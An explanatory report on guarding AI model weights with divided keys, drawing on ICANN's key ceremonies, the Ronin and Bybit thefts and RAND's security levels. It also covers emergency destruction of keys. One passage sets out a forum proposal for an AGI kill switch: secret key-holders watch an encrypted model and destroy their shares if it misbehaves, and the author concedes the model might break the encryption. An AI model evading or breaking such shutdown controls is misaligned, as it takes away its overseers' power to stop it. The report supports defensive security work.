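The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the answer, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has managed this key since 2010 through its IANA unit. Its staff use the key about four times a year, at filmed ceremonies.

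The root key signs only other keys. The American company Verisign holds the keys that sign the root's everyday records. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends IANA the public keys for the coming quarter a month or two before each ceremony.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two separate thresholds:

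- **Using the key.** The private key is whole, inside hardware security modules at guarded facilities. Three of seven "crypto officers" must be present to activate a module, each with a smartcard, and must stay for as long as it is active.
- **Recovering the key.** Each facility stores encrypted backups of the root key. A second key encrypts those backups, and seven "recovery key share holders" hold shares of it, any five of which can rebuild it.

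Everyone in both groups must come from a separate organisation, with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

The first threshold is multi-party approval enforced by a machine, and only the second is secret sharing. The cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy, so the protection comes from controlling the cards. They stay in IANA's building, in safe deposit boxes to which the officers hold the keys. If an officer refuses to turn up, the only physical barrier to the operator going ahead is a locked box, though cameras, witnesses and the certainty of a scandal also deter it. These safeguards may well be enough for an organisation that depends on public trust, but they would be a weak defence against a government that had seized the building.

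The recovery shares offer a different kind of protection, because decrypting a backup takes both the backup and five of the seven shares, and the shareholders cannot reach the backups. The high threshold makes theft less likely than loss. If each share independently had a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, a thief would collect five shares in about 0.0006% of cases, but the holders would lose three or more, leaving too few to recover the key, in 0.38%. ICANN can accept this because the shares are a last resort. As long as one module works, staff can use it to issue new shares. A laboratory that keeps its model's key only as shares has no such fallback, and should take that into account before adopting the 5-of-7 rule.

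IANA's rules also cover the ordinary ways shares get lost. Every recovery holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. The written recovery procedures must cover the loss of two shares, which would leave exactly five, the minimum needed for recovery. During delivery, no single courier may carry enough to rebuild a key, and if staff lose track of a package, they must treat the key inside as compromised. A new root key cannot enter service until its backups have reached every facility. Someone encrypting a model could likewise keep the original until each custodian has confirmed that their share works.

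#### What went wrong in 2020

In February 2020, a ceremony in California was delayed by several days. No custodian had lost anything, but staff could not open a safe, and a locksmith had to drill into it. The calculation at the start of this section counts only shares, but recovery also depends on locks, card readers and old software, any of which can fail for all the custodians at once.

The pandemic followed within weeks. Officers could not travel, and ICANN recalls that for a time they could attend only remotely. In April, staff opened the officers' boxes with keys the officers had sent by courier, while the officers watched by video. Staff also signed nine months' worth of keys in one session, instead of the usual three months' worth. IANA had revised its policy that month to allow signing further ahead when there is reasonable doubt that later ceremonies can be held. Under the current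 version, IANA withholds the extra signatures until they are due, and senior managers at both IANA and Verisign must approve the arrangement.

This kept the system running, but it gave the operator the means to act alone and left the officers only as witnesses. An emergency affects every custodian at once and creates pressure to concentrate access in whoever can still reach the building. A model's owners could decide in advance to keep the model locked during such a period. ICANN did not have that option because, under the policy, each signature expires within 21 days.

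Custodians can produce signatures in advance, but they have no good way to do the same with decryption. A thief could do little with stored signatures, because each one covers a particular set of keys for a particular period. Storing decrypted models would expose the files the custodians were supposed to protect.

#### Changing the key

ICANN originally planned to replace the root key every three years. The first replacement was due in 2017, but ICANN postponed it until October 2018 because many network operators had not updated their systems. ICANN generated a key for the second replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their supported life. According to slides from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators, ICANN generated another key in 2024, published it in January 2025 and scheduled its first use for 11 October 2026.

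ICANN announced that it had completed that change as planned and was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Abandoning the key did little harm because nothing depended on it yet. It would matter more if a hardware module held the only key to an archived model. The owner would have to move the key or re-encrypt the model before the manufacturer stopped supporting the device, and do so again every decade or so. Shares on paper avoid this problem but have others.

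The ceremonies also suggest how much effort reliability takes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) gives separate roles to an administrator who runs the ceremony, the people who control the safes, and several kinds of witness. For the February 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) publishes footage from three cameras, the script with departures marked by hand, and a fingerprint of the signing computer's operating system. Small departures from the script are still common. A crypto officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* remarked that one ceremony was the first in his two years without an exception to the script.

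IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers the complete loss of the root key. Replacing a signing key is difficult but possible, because its owner can generate another and persuade everyone to trust it. A new key cannot decrypt a file encrypted with the old one, so the custodians of an encrypted file need more protection against key loss than ICANN does.

### Nine keys and one company

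Ronin is a payment network built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, nine computers called validators each held a signing key, and withdrawals from the network's reserves needed signatures from five. On 23 March, thieves used five of these keys to withdraw cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million. American investigators attributed the theft to North Korean state hackers.

The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, so an intruder in its systems needed only one more signature. Sky Mavis could supply that too, because in November 2021, when the network was struggling with a surge of users, a separate organisation called the Axie DAO had allowed the company to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the thieves used it three months later.

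If each of the nine keys has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the formula gives a thief about a 0.003% chance of getting five or more. If one company holds four of the keys and a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into it, the risk rises to 1.1%, more than three hundred times higher. With the forgotten permission, breaking into the company was enough by itself, so the risk was 5%, the same as with a single key.

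Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight and began adding validators. The higher threshold would have stopped this theft, but security depends on how many separate organisations an attacker has to break into. An owner can find this number by listing the employer, building, administrator and software supplier for each share, then looking for the smallest set of these that gives access to enough shares to meet the threshold. The list should include temporary permissions, each with a date when it expires unless someone renews it.

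People who hold decryption keys can also be less independent than they appear. Benaloh and colleagues describe the 2022 general election in Franklin County, Idaho, where ordinary citizens acted as trustees with a threshold key. The county's election administrators gave them devices with the software already installed, and afterwards kept the devices in their own safes. Each device needed a trustee's fingerprint to activate it, but the administrators had also copied the keys to thumb drives in case a device failed, and they stored the drives in the same safes.

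Benaloh and colleagues explain that election organisers and their suppliers have a strong reason to keep copies of everything, even if they have no wish to read the votes, because people blame them when a volunteer loses a key and nobody can count the votes. An AI laboratory would be under the same pressure, since its own staff would have to explain why a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars had become unreadable. Someone outside the laboratory therefore needs to check that only the custodians hold shares.

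Switzerland's postal service has varied its equipment more, holding four of the keys for its online voting system on machines with four different operating systems so that a flaw in one does not expose all four keys. Several expert teams run the machines, but all seem to work under the postal service's authority. The regional governments also generate their own keys, which adds organisational independence, though Benaloh and colleagues could not tell how much these governments rely on hardware and software from the postal service.

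A theft of decryption keys would be harder to notice than the Ronin theft. Sky Mavis took six days to discover that one, after a user complained about a failed withdrawal, even though the missing money was visible on a public ledger. Someone who had gathered the five shares needed to rebuild a model's key could decrypt a stolen copy in private and leave no trace.

### A quorum that approved the wrong thing

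The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve in a wallet that needed signatures from several of its managers. On 21 February 2025, the managers approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. The message they actually signed replaced the program that ran the wallet, which gave thieves control of it. The thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, and the FBI again attributed the theft to North Korea.

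The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose web page the managers used to prepare and review transactions, and altered the page so that it behaved differently for Bybit's wallet. They did not steal the managers' keys or bribe anyone. Each manager confirmed the request on a separate hardware device, but the devices showed technical data that few people could have interpreted, so all the managers relied on the same false information from the web page.

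If three people each check a request against a separate source, and each has an even chance of spotting a fraud, one fraud in eight will get through. If all three check the same altered page, the second and third checks add almost nothing, and raising the threshold to five would not help much.

Ronin and Bybit both involved signing keys, and some of what happened has no parallel for a model. As long as the private key stays divided, a single decryption can't give an attacker control of all future decryptions, the way Bybit's signature gave away control of its wallet. But the same deception could easily be used on people who hold shares of a decryption key. An attacker might ask them to decrypt an old checkpoint for a safety test, but attach the ciphertext of the laboratory's most dangerous model. Or the file might be the right one, but the attacker might control the machine it is sent to.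 Benaloh and colleagues doubt that election trustees would notice if a curious authority added a few extra ciphertexts to the batch.

Before helping, custodians of a model would need an independent way to check which file the request would open and which machine would receive the key. One workable method is to give each custodian a printed list of the stored files with a short fingerprint of each encrypted data key. The custodian's own device, running software from a supplier that the laboratory did not choose, would calculate the fingerprint from the request and display it for comparison with the list. To check the machine, the custodian could telephone someone at the site on a number obtained beforehand and compare the fingerprint of the machine's key.

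IANA has a similar rule for the root key. Before signing Verisign's keys, staff must either trace them to the previous set or confirm them with known Verisign representatives through a separate channel. A false file from a hacked server would also have to pass that check.

When custodians must answer frequent requests, each request is another chance to deceive them. This favours threshold decryption, because a deceived custodian then gives away one result instead of the share itself.

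Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing human trustees with sealed processors that keep a signed log of every decryption. The processors would decrypt whatever the administrator submitted, and auditors would inspect the log afterwards. This could work for elections, where the threat of exposure may deter an official. For model weights, the audit would come too late, because discovering an improper decryption would not bring the weights back.

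### Choosing and replacing custodians

The cases most strongly support using separate employers and separate equipment. Ronin lacked separate employers, and Bybit's approvers shared a web page. The cases are weaker evidence for using separate countries. None of the four groups of custodians had to resist a government, and ICANN's two root-key facilities are both in the United States, so an American court could reach the modules and the backups wherever the officers live. Spreading a model's shares over several jurisdictions is still sensible, but it has no comparable track record. It also makes meetings slower to arrange. IANA promises only that it can arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice.

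Key holders who are independent of the owner may not be independent of one another. Minutes from IACR (2025) show that all three of the cryptographers' election trustees attended the same board meeting that July, and the association replaced Yung with its president, Michel Abdalla. Small expert communities often have nobody else to ask to serve as trustees. Even honest members may attend the same conferences, trust the same software and find it awkward to refuse a colleague.

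Custodians also leave and take their shares with them. Suppose each of five custodians has a 10% chance every year of dying, moving on or losing touch. If nobody replaces them, on average only 35% will remain after ten years, and the chance that fewer than three remain is 77%. If the others fill every vacancy at the end of each year, they lose the key only when three or more leave in the same year, and the risk over the decade falls to about 8%. Filling vacancies immediately would reduce it further. The shares also need to be refreshed after each departure, so that the old share doesn't work with the new ones.

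A custodian's death and a custodian's dismissal call for different rules. When a custodian dies, the heir or executor needs instructions for handing over the share, ideally in a sealed package whose recipient the other custodians have agreed on. A dismissed custodian should hand over the share to a successor chosen by someone other than the employer, and a waiting period before the successor receives it would give the other custodians time to object. IANA makes a named security role responsible for keeping the list of holders and organising handovers, which is worth copying because otherwise there is often no one responsible for filling a vacancy.

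Rehearsals also protect against the gradual loss of usable shares. Rebuilding the real data key for practice would expose it, so custodians who use Shamir's scheme can practise on a dummy file and check their real shares separately against the dealer's published numbers. Threshold decryption allows a fuller test. The laboratory encrypts a harmless message under the same public key, and the custodians decrypt it with their real shares and devices, without opening any model. If they do this once a year, with a different group of three of the five custodians each time, they will find a dead battery or a forgotten password while there is still time to replace the share.

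### What a few cases can't show

The 5% in the opening calculation is an illustration, and we can't get a better estimate from these cases. ICANN had held about sixty root-key ceremonies by early 2026 without losing the key. If each ceremony had a 5% chance of losing it, sixty successes in a row would still happen nearly one time in twenty, so we can't use this record to rule out most rates below 5%.

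The election record gives an equally imprecise estimate of how often trustees lose keys. Suppose the cryptographers had held fifteen yearly elections with three trustees each and lost one of the 45 keys. The estimated loss rate would be about 2% per trustee per election, with a standard 95% confidence interval from less than 0.1% to 12%. Across that range, a 3-of-3 election could fail as often as about every three years or less than once in five hundred years.

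The cases are also a biased sample, because failures are more likely to become known when they happen in public. Helios shows on a public page which trustees have uploaded their part, and anyone can see money leave a wallet on a public ledger. But a company that finds one of its five backup shares missing can quietly issue new ones, and an intelligence service that has copied two shares will not announce it. Successful schemes are mostly hidden too, apart from those like ICANN's that publish their records. So the cases show that particular failures happen, even to experts and to firms with a great deal to lose, but we can't use them to rank those failures by frequency.

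A laboratory could collect its own figures by recording the result of every yearly share check, including failures, but this would take many years. Checking five custodians every year for ten years would give only fifty results, and even if none showed a loss, they would still be compatible with a yearly loss rate of almost 6%.

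## Destroying a model by destroying its key

The owner of an encrypted model can destroy it by cryptographic erasure, which means making encrypted data unrecoverable by destroying every copy of its key. The ciphertext survives, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. The same thing happened by accident in the cryptographers' election, where every vote became permanently unreadable after one trustee lost a key.

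Erasing the file itself is slower and less certain than erasing its key. Overwriting a 2 TB model takes almost three hours on a hard drive that writes 200 MB a second, and the owner has to repeat this for every copy. Overwriting can also miss data on flash drives, which have spare storage cells that ordinary software cannot reach, according to the public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency. Erasing a key typically takes a fraction of a second. It also disables copies the owner can't get to, including any a thief has already taken.

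### Conditions for erasing a key

NIST's draft advises organisations to consider cryptographic erasure when:

- they encrypted all the data before storing it, including any virtual copies;
- they know where the key is stored and can erase it there;
- they erase every copy of the key;
- they can also erase any further key that encrypts the data key.

For a model, the hardest condition to meet is encryption before storage. Training software saves checkpoints regularly, and if it saves them unencrypted, traces of the unencrypted data may stay on the disk even if the files are encrypted later. The draft advises against relying on cryptographic erasure in that case, or when nobody knows what the disk held before. A laboratory that might want to destroy a model this way therefore has to encrypt its checkpoints from the start of training, before anyone knows whether the model will be dangerous.

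The draft also treats keys that exist outside the storage device, in backups or with a third party, as a risk, because someone could use them later to recover the data. A divided key always exists outside the device. The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2025), it clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable. The owner still has to account for every place the key has been.

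With threshold decryption, all the laboratory's data keys depend on one private key, so destroying three of its five shares makes every checkpoint unreadable at once. The custodians cannot reliably destroy only one checkpoint, because its encrypted data key has probably been copied along with the file. A laboratory that wants to destroy one model and keep the others has to give that model its own divided key.

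Custodians may keep their shares in hardware devices. FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for devices and software that handle keys, covers how such devices erase keys. atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024) summarises the rules by security level. At level 1, the lowest, erasure can be a manual procedure. From level 2 upwards, the device must indicate when erasure is complete. At level 4, it must be able to erase everything, including keys stored in protected form, and return to its factory state. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, the agency removed manual procedures from its guidance on this indicator in September 2025 because they belong to level 1. The indicator covers only the device itself, so a backup share that the custodian exported earlier would still work.

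### A crisis with five custodians

Suppose a laboratory protects a dangerous research model with a 3-of-5 key, and its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the ciphertext. Custodians 2, 4 and 5, who form a blocking group, destroy their shares within the hour. The two remaining shares reveal nothing about the key.

But researchers had opened the model on Wednesday for an experiment. The server that decrypted it still has the data key in memory so that it can reload the model after a crash. Eight accelerators, the chips that run the model, hold the decrypted weights. An automatic backup copied a checkpoint to cloud storage on Thursday, and a university has had its own copy since the spring. An intruder who reaches any of these doesn't need the shares, so burning them may have locked out only the custodians.

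The laboratory therefore needs a list of everything it has to erase, in an order it has agreed beforehand. For an intruder in the network, a sensible order would be:

1. Cut outside connections and stop all backup and copying jobs, so that no new copies appear during the clean-up.
2. Switch off the machines that are running the model. Their memory normally loses its contents within seconds or minutes, though a thief who cools the chips can make the data last longer.
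3. Erase stray copies of the data key. They may be in a key-management service, a crash report, a file that the server uses as extra memory, or the machine that first encrypted the model.
4. Erase decrypted weights on disks, including old checkpoints and the original that the laboratory encrypted.
5. Erase backups and automatic snapshots, or the keys to them if they were encrypted from the start.
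6. Get partners, cloud providers and outside testers to do the same with their copies, and with any fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model.
7. Destroy all five shares, any second copies, packages set aside for a custodian's heirs, and old shares from before a refresh.
8. Delete the ciphertext, in case someone has overlooked a copy of the key or breaks the cipher one day.

This order puts the reversible steps first. The laboratory can disconnect and switch off machines on mere suspicion, because the custodians can open the model again if the alarm proves false. But if soldiers were on their way to the custodians' homes, the custodians would have to destroy their shares first.

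Nobody can compile such a list in an hour, so the laboratory has to record each opening as it happens, with the machine, the people present and the date someone later wiped the machine. Keeping the model closed most of the time also helps, because every opening creates new copies to find.

### What a witness can confirm

After the fire, custodian 2 cannot prove to the laboratory that no copy of the share exists, because copying a number leaves the original unchanged. Custodian 2 could show the same empty safe and the same video of burning paper even if there were a photograph of the share in a drawer.

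An inspector can get better evidence of deletion from a sealed machine whose storage capacity is known. The inspector fills it with random data and asks for all of it back. If the machine has no other storage and no outside connection, returning the data correctly shows that it had no room for anything else. This could help show that a particular server no longer contains a terabyte of weights. It can't show that a 32-byte share is gone, because a share that small can be kept on a scrap of paper.

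Witnesses can at least confirm that custodian 2 burned a genuine share and not a slip with some other number on it. If the dealer used Feldman's method, the witnesses can watch a device check the share against the published numbers and then watch the share burn. Their evidence is stronger if the custodian had never seen the share before, either because it came in a sealed, numbered bag or because a device generated it and cannot export it.

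Burning three of the five shares would be enough to destroy the key if no custodian had kept a hidden copy. Burning all five protects against such copies. The table is based on a 10% chance that each custodian who burns a share has kept a copy, independently of the others.

| Shares burned | Shares left | Hidden copies needed to recover the key | Chance that enough exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
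| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.86% |

The material a share is stored on also matters, because paper is easier to destroy completely than a USB stick. NIST's draft warns that shooting a hole through a storage device can leave parts of it readable in a laboratory. The draft recommends against shredding devices that hold anything but the least sensitive data, and lists burning to ash and melting among the alternatives.

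Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee in theory. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a form of encryption that lets the holder of a ciphertext prove they have deleted it. It works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it the wrong way destroys the information in it.

Suppose the dealer sends custodian 2 a share masked by bits stored in photons. Each photon carries a 0 or a 1 in one of two settings, upright or diagonal, and only the dealer knows which. Measuring a photon in the right setting gives the bit, but measuring it in the other gives a random answer and erases the bit. Of eight photons, four are upright and carry the bits that mask the share, and four are diagonal and serve as a test.

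To delete the share, the custodian measures all eight photons in the diagonal setting and reports the results. This destroys the four bits that hid the share, and the dealer checks the results for the other four photons. A custodian who had secretly measured every photon in the upright setting would have to guess those four results, and would pass one time in 16. With hundreds of photons, the chance of passing is negligible. Real schemes also mix the hidden bits together so that someone who saves a few of them learns nothing.

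A custodian who passes the test cannot recover the share even after learning the settings. James Bartusek and Justin Raizes extended this approach to secret sharing in 2024. The approach covers only shares that nobody has read. A custodian needs the settings to use a share, which then becomes an ordinary number that anyone can copy. It also doesn't cover decrypted weights, which are ordinary data from the start. The custodians would also have to keep quantum states undisturbed for years, which no current device can do reliably.

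### Emergency destruction on a ship and an aircraft

The best records of people destroying secrets in a hurry come from military intelligence. On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship. The NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* reports that the crew spent 20 to 40 minutes destroying secret material before the North Koreans boarded. The order to prepare had come fairly early, but the crew didn't begin until the North Koreans opened fire.

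Up to eleven men worked in a small space with a few axes and sledgehammers. They smashed the front panels of the intercept equipment, but this jammed the machines in their racks and protected the parts inside. NSA estimated that they destroyed only about 5% of the equipment beyond repair. They burned papers in two or three rubbish bins and packed others into weighted bags, laundry bags and mattress covers, but threw only one bag overboard. NSA estimated that the North Koreans got between 50% and 80% of the classified documents.

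The ship also carried encryption keys from the previous November and December, which the crew should already have destroyed. Their superiors had posted a list authorising this, but the post office returned it undelivered. Navy rules required the crew to destroy the keys even without the list. Officials assumed the crew had done so, so until the crew came home eleven months later, nobody reviewed the messages those keys protected. The Soviet Union had probably recorded many of those messages, and could read them if North Korea passed on the keys.

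Old shares of a model's key create the same danger if custodians keep them after a refresh.

NSA judged that losing the encryption machines did little harm, because an enemy would also need the current keys. That reasoning was sound, but according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, NSA did not realise that the Soviet Union was already getting such keys from John Walker's spy ring. A model's owner who is deciding whether a stolen ciphertext is harmless may likewise not know what else the thief has.

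On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later, and its crew of 24 left it about 55 minutes after the collision. The main account, the U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft. The Intercept made the assessment public in *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

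They did throw out most of the encryption keys and two of the three laptops used to study radar signals. But many documents and the two computers with the most sensitive software stayed on board. Someone had thrown one of these computers to the floor to break its hard drive. When investigators repeated this in a laboratory, the drive was undamaged.

The review named poor training as the primary cause. Only one of the crew had practised emergency destruction in flight, and eight had received no training in it. Their main tool was a blunt hatchet about 40 centimetres long. They also used the metal box of encryption keys as a hammer until it burst open, and they lost time gathering up the keys that scattered around the cabin.

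Communication also failed. Helmets and engine noise made announcements almost unintelligible. The officer responsible for the communications intelligence material expected the aircraft to come down in the sea and decided not to throw the material out. A colleague who knew they were going to land didn't pass this on. The mission commander left the aircraft believing everything was gone, although nobody had searched it. The crew had also brought classified material they didn't need for the mission, and the list they left behind was incomplete.

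Only the handling of the keys went well. Officials replaced all of them except a worldwide GPS key within 15 hours of the landing. The review credits a system designed on the assumption that enemies will capture equipment, with keys that normally change every day. A declassified NSA account describes the same principle at the time of the *Pueblo*.

Changing keys protects future messages, but not a model whose ciphertext a thief already has. The owner has to destroy the old key and every copy of it, so the crews' other mistakes are more relevant. Custodians can practise with dummy shares, keep a suitable destruction tool beside the real shares and destroy expired shares on schedule. They should also keep a working telephone until everyone has confirmed the destruction. The EP-3E's crew erased a secure radio's frequencies by cutting its power, and could use the radio again only because an officer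 remembered the right frequency.

Custodians also need to record what they destroyed. The *Pueblo*'s crew had destroyed some keys but couldn't identify which, so NSA had to assume all of them were compromised. If two of five custodians report burning their shares and a third can't be sure, the owner has to plan as if the model can still be opened.

### Who can give the order

Custodians who accept that a dangerous model might have to be destroyed need to agree on what would trigger its destruction. With a 3-of-5 key, they can decide by majority without any extra mechanism, because any three of them can make the key unrecoverable by destroying their shares, even if the other two object. Three custodians would have to believe a false alarm for it to cause the key's destruction, but one convincing report could deceive them all, as happened at Bybit.

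Destroying a model by mistake is expensive. Suppose the model cost $78 million to train, the figure reported for GPT-4, and one alarm in twenty is real. Assuming destruction always prevents the harm from a theft, destroying the model at every alarm is worthwhile only if that harm would exceed $1.56 billion. This is a reason to disconnect the machines first and vote on the shares afterwards.

A vote also requires reaching enough custodians in time. If each has a 70% chance of answering the phone within an hour, at least three will answer 84% of the time, so about one emergency in six would pass without a decision. Coercion is harder than with a single decision-maker, because an attacker has to threaten three custodians to get the model destroyed, or stop three from acting to prevent its destruction.

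One officer could decide faster, but the dealer would have to divide the key differently. The dealer can use the missile-battery arrangement, with the officer in the commander's place and the five custodians sharing the other number. The officer can then destroy the model in seconds, and can also block anyone from opening it. However, one mistaken or frightened person, or one fire, is enough to lose the model. If each share and the officer's number have a 10% risk of loss, the chance of losing the model by accident rises from 0.86% to almost 11%.

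The officer might not answer the telephone either, and with a 70% chance of answering is harder to reach than a quorum of the five custodians. Giving a deputy a second copy would make erasure harder, because both copies would have to be erased. Instead, the officers on duty would need a single device that any of them could order to erase the number. If an attacker detained all the officers, three custodians could still destroy their shares.

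Automatic expiry destroys the key without anyone having to give an order. The devices holding the shares erase them unless three custodians renew them by a regular deadline, say, monthly. This suits a model whose owner might go bankrupt or lose control of the building, since the model becomes unreadable when the custodians stop cooperating or disappear. An attacker would have to force three custodians to renew to preserve the model, but could destroy it just by keeping three of them away. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who already has three working shares from using them before the deadline.

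The main weakness of expiry is that ordinary absences can trigger it. If each custodian has a 10% chance of missing any given month, fewer than three will renew in 0.86% of months, and the chance of destroying the model by accident within ten years is 64%. Waiting for three such months in a row would reduce this to less than 0.01% if absences were independent. But one event can keep several custodians away at once, as when the pandemic stopped ICANN's officers from travelling in 2020. Expiry also requires a device that has a reliable clock and prevents anyone from copying the share out, so a share on paper can't expire.

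Acting on any of the three triggers can conflict with the law. A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation usually has to preserve relevant evidence, and a model that has caused harm may be the most important evidence. In the United States, deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can lead to 20 years in prison. Even switching off a server can erase traces of the intruder.

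Custodians who vote can take legal advice first and record their reasons, although each of them may then be personally responsible. A lone officer with a few minutes to act may have no time to get advice. If shares expire unless they are renewed, doing nothing destroys the evidence. Once a duty to preserve the model arises, someone therefore has to make sure that the custodians keep renewing their shares, and it would be difficult to claim that a missed deadline was an accident.

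The owner can reduce the conflict by keeping test results, usage logs and a fingerprint of the model under a separate key. These records would remain after the model was destroyed, but investigators could not run new tests on the model. A regulator or court could also require the custodians to lock the model without destroying it, which preserves the evidence but leaves the shares open to theft until the case ends.

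### Destroying shares to stop a running model

In the crisis described above, burning the shares did not stop the copy of the model that was already running. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an internet forum, would avoid this problem by never decrypting the model. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

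The developer would train and run the model entirely under homomorphic encryption, so that it worked only with encrypted inputs and outputs. A quorum of key-holders would have to take part whenever anyone sent the model readable data or read its answers. An obfuscated program, whose internal workings nobody can read, would combine their shares so that no one ever saw the whole key.

The key-holders, whose identities would be secret, would monitor the model's inputs and outputs. If they saw bad behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to prevent a quorum. The model might keep computing, but ideally it could no longer "legibly understand or manipulate the world", because nobody could translate between its encrypted data and ordinary data. Stolen weights would be useless for the same reason.

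The proposal lists many limits. Homomorphic encryption and obfuscation need so much computation that the system could not compete commercially with an ordinary one. Putting every question and answer through a quorum would create a bottleneck. Requiring more key-holders would improve security but make the system harder to use and increase the risk of losing it.

An outsider might break the obfuscation, steal enough shares and release the model. The model might also break the encryption, and nobody knows how intelligent it would have to be. The author leaves open who should hold the shares and what should count as bad behaviour. The author also acknowledges that the key-holders might not recognise bad behaviour, since the effects of the model's answers are hard to predict. When readers objected that people would be the weakest link, the author agreed and called the scheme a marginal improvement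 on a physical off switch, to be used alongside one.

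## What security standards and AI developers require

Most published guidance for AI laboratories recommends encrypting stored weights and preventing any one person from copying them. To prevent such copying, it usually recommends multi-party approval, which keeps the encryption key in one piece. Little of this guidance mentions splitting the key.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) introduced the scale that most later guidance uses. Each level describes the protection a laboratory needs against a stronger class of attacker, and includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists what RAND asks for on keys and approval.

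| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption and key storage | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption | Access only for relevant staff, with a log |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key-management system | A hardware token for sensitive access |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Weights and keys on machines with no less-secure uses | Two people for changes to sensitive code, and several for each full copy of the weights |
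| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | A key that exists only inside a sealed processor | More than two people for physical access, and a delay of about a day before code changes take effect |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No alternative way to retrieve a lost key | Nobody works with the system alone |

At levels 2 and 3, RAND divides permission among several people but leaves the key whole in the key-management system. At level 3, at most 20 people may be able to copy the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. A dishonest employee or executive therefore needs accomplices, but an executive may be able to order junior colleagues to approve.

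Taken literally, RAND's rule for level 4 prevents a laboratory from splitting the key among custodians. The rule requires a sealed processor to generate the key, store the only copy and run approved code that cannot output it. If the chip fails, its copy of the model becomes unreadable, so the laboratory needs another copy of the model encrypted under a different key, and it could split that key.

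A 3-of-5 scheme seems compatible with RAND's ban on alternative retrieval at level 5, provided that the shares are the only means of access. ICANN's arrangement for the internet's root key would break the rule, because its recovery shares provide a second way to obtain a key that its hardware modules already hold. RAND also wants someone to develop devices that store the weights themselves, run the model internally and never release the weights. It asks for an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels, so a laboratory would have to establish what RAND meant before ordering one.

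When RAND (2024) announced the levels, it described them as guidelines and advised against treating them as requirements. It also thought that nobody could yet reach level 5. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), organisations can now use proven technology to build level 5 facilities for running models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Few commercial services could operate under these limits, but a dangerous model that researchers use only occasionally might.

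### The 2026 standards

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) expands the third level into 262 controls. They address 31 attack methods feasible for organised criminals or insiders. RAND expects that a laboratory could introduce the controls in stages within six to twelve months. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that NIST maintains for American government systems and that many companies also use.

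Under the catalogue's dual-authorisation control, AC-3(2), two authorised people must approve an action, which may be the use of a key stored whole on a server. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation is easy when each approver has an account, but with a divided key, the custodians would have to reshare it each time, and former custodians might keep their old shares.

Another NIST control, SC-12(1), calls for data to remain available when users lose their keys. NIST lists key escrow, in which someone else holds a spare key, as a common way to do this, but RAND rules it out at level 5. Secret sharing comes close to meeting both requirements, because the owner can lose some shares and still recover the key without anyone holding a spare. A further control, CP-9(7), requires two people to authorise the deletion of backups. Destroying a 3-of-5 key takes three custodians,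 but one administrator could still delete the ciphertext unless a separate rule prevented it.

In RAND's guide to securing the AI lifecycle, control MW.CPMW-2 covers encrypting weights while a developer generates and stores them, MW.CPMW-3 covers encrypting stored weights in hardware, and MW.ISM-2 calls for a central inventory of models in production. None of the three specifies how many people control a key, but custodians need the inventory because they can't destroy copies that nobody has recorded.

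#### The draft for the strongest attackers

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, named after RAND's fifth security level, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. A laboratory can meet the standard's two-person control, AC-3(2), by splitting the key or by using an approval workflow. In both cases, at least one of the two people must be a "custodian", which the draft defines as an employee at the highest of five vetting levels, not necessarily someone who holds a key share.

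Suppose 20 employees can authorise access to the weights, any two are enough, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least two are willing is 1.7%. If the custodian rule applies, with five of the 20 as custodians and at least one required to take part, the chance that two willing employees can open the model falls to 0.8%. If only the five custodians can authorise access, and any two are still enough, it falls to 0.1%. The size of the group matters as much as the two-person rule, whether the employees hold shares or only click "approve".

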